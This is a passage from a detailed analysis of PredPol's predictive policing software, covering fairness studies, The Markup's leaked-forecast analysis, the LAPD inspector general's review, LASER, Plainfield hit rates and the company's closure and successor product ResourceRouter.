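In a second study, *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing* (Mohler, Raje and colleagues, 2018), the founders and their co-authors estimated how much patrol each racial group would receive. They fitted a model to Indianapolis crime data from 2012 and had it choose 50 hot spots for every day of 2013. For each group, they divided the number of members living in the day's hot spots by the group's population in the city. By this measure, Latino residents would have received two to four times as much patrol as white residents, depending on the type of crime, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much.

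The Indianapolis model used past crime and the racial makeup of each area as inputs. PredPol did not use racial makeup, so these figures do not describe its product exactly.

The researchers also built a fairer variant. The usual way to fit such a model is to maximize its log-likelihood, a measure of how well it matches the recorded crimes. The variant instead maximizes

log-likelihood − χF

where F is the sum of the squared differences in patrol per person between each pair of groups, and χ (chi) sets how heavily those differences count. With a large χ, patrol came out nearly even for robbery and car theft, and Black and Latino residents received 20 to 35 percent more than white residents for assault and burglary. Accuracy suffered. Relative to the area they covered, the ordinary model's hot spots captured 30 to 250 percent more crime than the variant's. The variant still captured at least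 six times as much as random squares would have.

PredPol did not adopt the variant. MacDonald told The Markup that the change would have reduced protection for the neighborhoods with the most victims. The researchers had raised the same concern, but only for the case in which minority neighborhoods really had more victims. If biased arrests had inflated the records instead, some of the ordinary model's greater accuracy would be an illusion, and the variant might be preferable. Finding out which was true would have required evidence from each city, but MacDonald said the company did not give the study to its police customers, because it was academic work done independently of PredPol. HunchLab, a competitor, did try to even out the number of predictions each neighborhood received, according to its creator.

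### The leaked forecasts

Until December 2021, outsiders could not examine the forecasts that police actually received. That month, The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo published an analysis of 5.9 million forecasts for 38 agencies. The journalists had found them on an unsecured server through a link on the LAPD's website. They matched each forecast to its census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, and compared the 5 percent of block groups that had the most forecasts with the jurisdiction as a whole.

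In 84 percent of jurisdictions, the most-targeted block groups had a higher Black or Latino share than the jurisdiction as a whole. This figure seems to include every jurisdiction where either group was overrepresented in those block groups. If so, it is less striking than it sounds, because if each group independently had an even chance of being overrepresented, at least one would be in 75 percent of jurisdictions. Black residents were overrepresented in 66 percent of jurisdictions and Latino residents in 55 percent. White residents were overrepresented in only 21 percent, which is harder to put down to chance.

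The journalists also calculated how closely the number of forecasts followed the makeup of all the block groups in each jurisdiction, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. The median correlations were weak:

| Residents or households | Median correlation with number of forecasts |
|---|---|
| Black | 0.16 |
| Latino | 0.14 |
| Asian | −0.07 |
| White | −0.26 |
| Household income under $45,000 | 0.27 |
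| Household income over $200,000 | −0.21 |

Block groups are much larger than prediction boxes, which may hide some of the pattern. In one mostly white block group in the Northridge area of Los Angeles, every forecast fell on a block where almost all residents were Latino. The Markup checked 46 mostly white block groups whose populations had changed little since the 2010 census, and in 36 of them the forecasts concentrated on blocks with higher Black or Latino shares. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the general trend. In some of them, many boxes covered shopping center parking lots, and The Markup counted those forecasts toward whoever lived nearby.

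Eleven agencies supplied arrest records. The most-targeted block groups had more arrests per person than their jurisdictions overall, but arrest rates in the predicted areas were about the same on days with and without a forecast. In the ten places where the journalists could compare weekly averages, they found no strong correlation between forecasts and arrests. This could mean that patrols in the predicted areas did not lead to more arrests, or that the forecasts seldom led officers to go there. Nearly every agency refused to release data on officers' visits to these areas.

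### Which comparison to make

Suppose that one neighborhood has 50 percent of a city's residents, 60 percent of its burglaries, 70 percent of its reported burglaries and 80 percent of its prediction boxes. Its share of boxes can validly be compared with any of the other three shares. The 30-point gap with its share of residents shows how unevenly residents are exposed to patrols. The 20-point gap with its share of burglaries shows how far patrols depart from the need for protection, and the 10-point gap with its share of reported burglaries shows how much the software exaggerates the differences in its data. Even a perfect forecast can exaggerate those differences. If every square in one neighborhood is slightly riskier than every square elsewhere, a list of the 20 riskiest squares will leave out the rest of the city.

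The Markup compared PredPol's forecasts with population data and found that Black, Latino and poor residents were often more exposed to the patrols the software recommended. That exposure matters if police presence leads to needless stops and arrests. The analysis doesn't show that the forecasts picked the wrong places, and the journalists could not check whether the predicted crimes occurred.

MacDonald replied that areas received more boxes because their residents reported more crime. That fits how the software worked, but police activity also supplied some of its data. In Elgin, Illinois, police made 121 arrests at a low-income housing complex in less than three years. The city's deputy police chief said those incidents went into the algorithm along with 911 calls. PredPol made 2,900 forecasts for the complex over 29 months, compared with 154 for a mostly white area about four miles away.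 Without the underlying reports, nobody can tell how much of that difference came from residents' calls and how much from police already being there.

Comparing forecasts with actual victimization is harder still because, as Akpinar and colleagues point out, the US crime victimization survey publishes results for the nation and for urban, suburban and rural areas, but not for neighborhoods. As a partial substitute, *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's crime records with those of similar areas and flags the ones that look unusual. An unusual record may be a reason to investigate, but the method can't estimate how many crimes are missing from it.

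## What audits and police records show, and how the product ended

By 2018 the Los Angeles Police Department had used PredPol for seven years, and its patrol cars were recording when they entered and left the prediction boxes. Those records show how closely officers followed the forecasts after the field trial ended.

### The inspector general's review

On July 24, 2018, the Los Angeles Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the LAPD, held a special meeting on data-driven policing. It heard from police commanders, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local activist group. Three weeks later the commission ordered a review of PredPol and another program, LASER. The commission's Office of the Inspector General published the review on March 12, 2019.

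By then PredPol was available in all 21 of the LAPD's geographic areas. The department used it for only two kinds of crime, car theft and burglary or theft from vehicles, both of which carry little risk of a feedback loop.

The inspector general downloaded the GPS records for January 2019 from PredPol's website. In that month, police cars made 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes and spent 1,293 hours in them:

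| Length of visit | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds or less | 13,645 | 56% |
| 31 seconds to 1 minute | 4,206 | 17% |
| 1 to 5 minutes | 4,419 | 18% |
| 5 to 10 minutes | 656 | 3% |
| 10 minutes to 1 hour | 1,126 | 5% |
| More than 1 hour | 195 | 1% |

Nearly three-quarters of the visits lasted less than a minute, and many of these were probably cars passing through. Only about one in 18 lasted the ten minutes or so that Koper had found necessary for a lasting effect in his Minneapolis study.

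The total is about two hours per area per day. In the field trial, officers spent 617 minutes a day in the algorithm's boxes, roughly five times as much. The real gap may be smaller, because the trial's figure probably came from officers' own logs. Even if the trial was right that 1,000 minutes of patrol prevented about one crime, two hours a day would prevent about one crime per area every eight or nine days.

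The visits were also very uneven, with about two-thirds of the boxes getting ten or fewer during the month and eight getting more than 200. The two boxes where police spent the most time both contained LAPD facilities, so some of the recorded patrol time was officers coming to work.

The inspector general concluded that PredPol's effect on the community seemed limited, since most visits were short and the busiest boxes were mainly in business areas. That is reasonable for most boxes, because an officer who drives through in 30 seconds is unlikely to search anyone, though also unlikely to deter much crime. But the records did not show which stops or arrests took place in the boxes, so they can't rule out harm where police stayed longer.

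### Why the review could not say whether crime fell because of PredPol

The recorded figures looked encouraging. A dashboard built by Palantir, a data analysis company, showed that patrol time in the boxes, known as dosage, rose 41 percent from 2017 to 2018, to 28,264 hours. Vehicle crime fell 3 percent.

PredPol's website gave very different figures from Palantir's. In the Devonshire area, Palantir counted 3,877 hours of dosage for the year and PredPol counted 901. In Harbor, Palantir counted 9 hours and PredPol 373. Palantir's system relied on officers to log their visits, and they could forget to sign in or out. PredPol's system used GPS, but it had errors too. It recorded five visits of more than ten hours each, and the officers' activity logs showed them answering calls and doing other work elsewhere during those hours.

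Because of these discrepancies, the LAPD still had no reliable count, after seven years, of how much patrol PredPol had produced. The inspector general therefore did not compare patrol time in the boxes with crime by area or by quarter. Even with accurate records, before-and-after figures could not have ruled out other causes for a change in crime. The review recommended that the department reconcile the two systems, keep police stations out of the boxes, publish regular figures and look for independent evaluators.

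### LASER

Much of the review dealt with LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration), which people often confuse with PredPol. Unlike PredPol, LASER singled out individuals. It began in the Newton area in 2011 to target gun violence and other violent crime, and had spread to 16 areas by the time of the review.

Analysts gave a person five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a past arrest with a handgun and a violent crime, plus one point for every "quality police contact" in the last two years. Each area was supposed to list the 12 people with the most points as "Chronic Offenders". Officers might then send them letters, visit their homes or check whether they were complying with parole. The points for police contacts could create their own feedback loop, since a stop could raise a person's score and so lead to more stops.

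In practice, some areas ignored the scoring. The inspector general found 637 people in the database, 112 of whom had no points. Among those with detailed scores, 44 percent had at most one arrest for violent crime. Of the people on the active list, 53 percent were Latino and 31 percent were Black, close to those groups' shares of arrests for violent crime. Like the comparison in PredPol's arrest study, this one can't reveal bias in the arrests themselves.

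For the place-based half of LASER, analysts drew zones around clusters of gun crime and kept them for at least nine months. From 2017 to 2018, violent crime fell 5 percent inside the zones and 4 percent outside them. The patrol figures for these zones were also unreliable, because about half of the recorded hours came from empty parked cars, many of them at police facilities inside a zone.

PredPol did not score people, so the findings about the Chronic Offender list are not evidence against it. But the two programs were hard to separate politically, because the same department ran both, measured both in "dosage" and defended both before the same commission.

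### How Los Angeles dropped PredPol

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition wanted the city to abolish both programs rather than improve them. In May 2018, two months before the commission's hearing, it published its own report against predictive policing. The LAPD stopped entering data into the Chronic Offender database after the hearing. In April 2019, a month after the inspector general's review, Chief Michel Moore ended LASER altogether.

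The department kept using PredPol for another year. In October 2019 it announced changes to how it used the software, but these did not satisfy the coalition. Moore ended its use in a memo dated April 15, 2020, and announced the decision to the Police Commission on April 21. He blamed pandemic budget cuts and said the hundreds of thousands of dollars PredPol was projected to cost should go to more essential work. The activists said their campaign had ended the program.

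The budget explanation is plausible because the city's revenue had just collapsed, but it is incomplete. The inspector general reported that in March 2019 the LAPD was getting the software for free, apart from indirect costs such as the Palantir dashboard. So Moore seems to have been declining a future bill more than cutting an existing one. If the LAPD had valued the forecasts, it might have paid that bill or gone back to PredPol when money was less tight, but it did neither.

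The campaign had helped bring about the hearing, which led to the review, and the review found no clear evidence of a benefit that Moore could have cited to defend the software. The pandemic probably determined when the program ended, and the campaign and the weak evidence probably explain why it was among the first things cut. Moore did not concede that PredPol was biased.

The LAPD continued to use crime data to choose where to patrol. In 2019 it told the inspector general that it planned to move to "precision policing", which would combine intensive crime analysis with more neighborhood engagement. In 2020 it introduced a similar strategy called Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing. Analysts and commanders would still pick locations from crime records, but without PredPol's formula. The coalition regarded this as the old approach under a new name. Any bias in the crime records could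 still affect where police patrolled.

### Other cities

In June 2020, Santa Cruz, one of PredPol's first two customers, became the first American city to ban predictive policing. New Orleans passed a ban that December, and Oakland followed in early 2021. Other police departments had ended their subscriptions without a ban, including those in Palo Alto and Mountain View, California, by 2019.

Elgin, Illinois, also stopped using the software. Its deputy police chief, Adam Schuessler, likened it to "policing bias-by-proxy" in The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021). The city's police chief, Ana Lalley, wrote in a 2019 master's thesis quoted by The Markup that officers questioned the forecasts, and that many believed their own experience led them to similar predictions. When the department raised this, the company warned that the software might not be very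 effective in places with little crime.

### Plainfield

Plainfield, New Jersey, was the best place to test the forecasts outside a trial, because its police ignored them. The city of about 54,000 people paid $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for an extension. Captain David Guarino told The Markup, for its article *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, that he didn't believe the department had used the software often, "if at all". Yet the company's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant praising it. The sergeant said he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes and described a robbery ten feet from a prediction, though Guarino did not know of the robbery.

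The journalists got the city's forecasts from the leak behind their 2021 analysis. From February 25 to December 18, 2018, PredPol made 23,760 predictions for Plainfield, and officers entered the box during the forecast shift in 129 cases. The Markup dropped those cases, which left 23,631 unpatrolled predictions. It counted a prediction as correct if police later had a report of a crime of the predicted type in that box during that shift. To allow for imprecise addresses, it enlarged the boxes from 500 to 600 feet on a side.

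Fewer than 100 predictions were correct, a hit rate of less than 0.5 percent. The hit rate was 0.6 percent for robbery and aggravated assault, which PredPol forecast as a single category, and 0.1 percent for burglary.

PredPol could not have scored much higher, because it made far more predictions than there were crimes. Plainfield had 139 reported robberies and aggravated assaults in those ten months, and PredPol made 5,722 unpatrolled predictions of them. If every one of those crimes had matched one prediction, the hit rate would still have been only 2.4 percent. Some crimes matched more than one prediction because boxes and shifts overlapped, but this makes little difference. The software produced 80 predictions a day, while the most crimes of any kind reported in the city in one day was 22.

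The Markup also wrote that PredPol did only slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map". That can be checked with a rough calculation for robbery and assault:

1. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so one enlarged box covers about 0.215 percent of the city.
2. The 139 crimes occurred over 297 days, and each shift lasted 11 hours and 15 minutes. That makes about 0.22 crimes per shift.
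3. A box placed at random would therefore match a crime about 0.22 × 0.00215 = 0.00047 of the time, or 0.05 percent.

The same calculation for burglary gives 0.04 percent. Set beside the actual results, the two categories look very different:

| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Reported crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes predicted | 20 | 8 |
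| Hit rate | 0.56% | 0.08% |
| Hit rate of random boxes | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Hit rate with one correct prediction per crime | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| Capture rate | 14% | 7% |

For robbery and assault, the forecasts were about 12 times as good as boxes chosen at random. For burglary they were only twice as good, and random boxes would do that well roughly one time in 20, so comparing the burglary forecasts to throwing darts is close to fair. This result is awkward for PredPol because its aftershock theory had the best support for burglary.

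Doing better than random selection is not much of an achievement, however, because an officer who knows Plainfield would not pick places at random. As in Los Angeles, nobody has compared the forecasts with a map of the past year's crime.

Plainfield's 0.6 percent is not comparable to the 4.7 percent from the Los Angeles trial, which PredPol's founders presented as a success. The Plainfield figure is a hit rate, the share of predictions that matched a crime, while the Los Angeles figure is a capture rate, the share of crimes that fell inside the predicted areas. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that the software became eight times worse. In the trial's Southwest division, 46 crimes fell inside the algorithm's boxes over 117 days. With 20 boxes a day, the hit rate there was at most about 2 percent.

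Plainfield's overall capture rate was 10 percent, or 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the types PredPol forecast there. It isn't directly comparable with the Los Angeles rate, because the boxes covered a different share of the area and The Markup required the type of crime to match. A fairer comparison is with random boxes in the same place. In Southwest, the algorithm captured nearly five times as much crime as random boxes did. In Plainfield, the robbery and assault boxes covered at most about 2 percent of the city at any moment but captured 14 percent of those crimes, at least seven times as much as random boxes would be expected to.

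Unreported crime may have made some correct forecasts look wrong. The Markup cites a federal survey in which only 41 percent of victims of violent crime went to the police. Even if that share applied in Plainfield and the forecasts were as accurate for unreported crimes as for reported ones, the hit rate for robbery and assault would rise only to about 1.4 percent.

The Markup also asked the other 37 police agencies in its earlier investigation whether a forecast had ever led directly to an arrest, and none could name one. Their answers are weak evidence of whether the software worked as intended, since PredPol sent officers to deter crime rather than catch anyone in the act.

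### The closure and ResourceRouter

PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, was already selling services besides forecasts. In 2022 it offered the police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service, and only the most expensive included automated patrol guidance. San Ramon bought the cheapest, according to The Markup.

The first public sign of PredPol's end came on August 8, 2023, from SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, which sells microphones that detect gunfire. Its chief executive, Ralph Clark, told investors in the *SSTI Q2 2023 Earnings Call* (2023) that the company had already hired PredPol's engineers. He said it was also negotiating to buy PredPol's patents and some other intellectual property, and to move PredPol's customers to its own product, ResourceRouter. Clark did not expect the deal to materially affect SoundThinking's finances in the near term.

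In late September, the magazine Wired reported that Geolitica would shut down at the end of the year. Geolitica did not announce this on its website or social media. SoundThinking took on Geolitica's engineers but not its senior leadership. Sam Klepper, SoundThinking's senior vice president, told The Markup that the company had not bought any of Geolitica's crime prediction technology or source code. EFF, a digital rights group, overstated the deal when it described SoundThinking as reportedly buying Geolitica. It urged cities to ban both companies' predictive tools.

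SoundThinking already had a forecasting system. In 2018 it had bought HunchLab, PredPol's competitor, and developed it into the product it now calls ResourceRouter, which is still predictive policing by the usual definition. According to SoundThinking's *Form 10-K* for 2023, the software uses several years of crime data to pick the places in each officer's beat with the highest risk during the shift. A timer tells the officer how long to stay, often 15 minutes.

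ResourceRouter's forecasts use different inputs from PredPol's. According to SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter Frequently Asked Questions*, it builds a separate model for each type of crime and adds data such as weather, holidays, upcoming events and the locations of liquor establishments. It forecasts only serious crimes, such as robbery, burglary and gunfire, and leaves out the minor offenses that police record mostly when they are already in the area. It also limits how long and how often officers patrol the same spot. These are sensible ways to counter the feedback loop, and PredPol's customers could have used some of them.

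They don't solve the problem of uneven reporting, and the gunfire data may make it worse. In cities that have SoundThinking's microphones, ResourceRouter uses their alerts. The company cites an estimate that residents do not report about 80 percent of the gunshots the system detects. If that is right, the same amount of gunfire could produce about five times as many records in a neighborhood with microphones as in one without. Unless the model corrects for this, it could send more patrols to neighborhoods with microphones.

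SoundThinking (2025) announced that the number of ResourceRouter customers had more than doubled in 2024. It gave no totals, and it attributed the growth mainly to features that have little to do with forecasting, such as displaying warrants and gate codes for buildings on officers' phones. In 2026 SoundThinking was still advertising the product's "automated patrol assignments".
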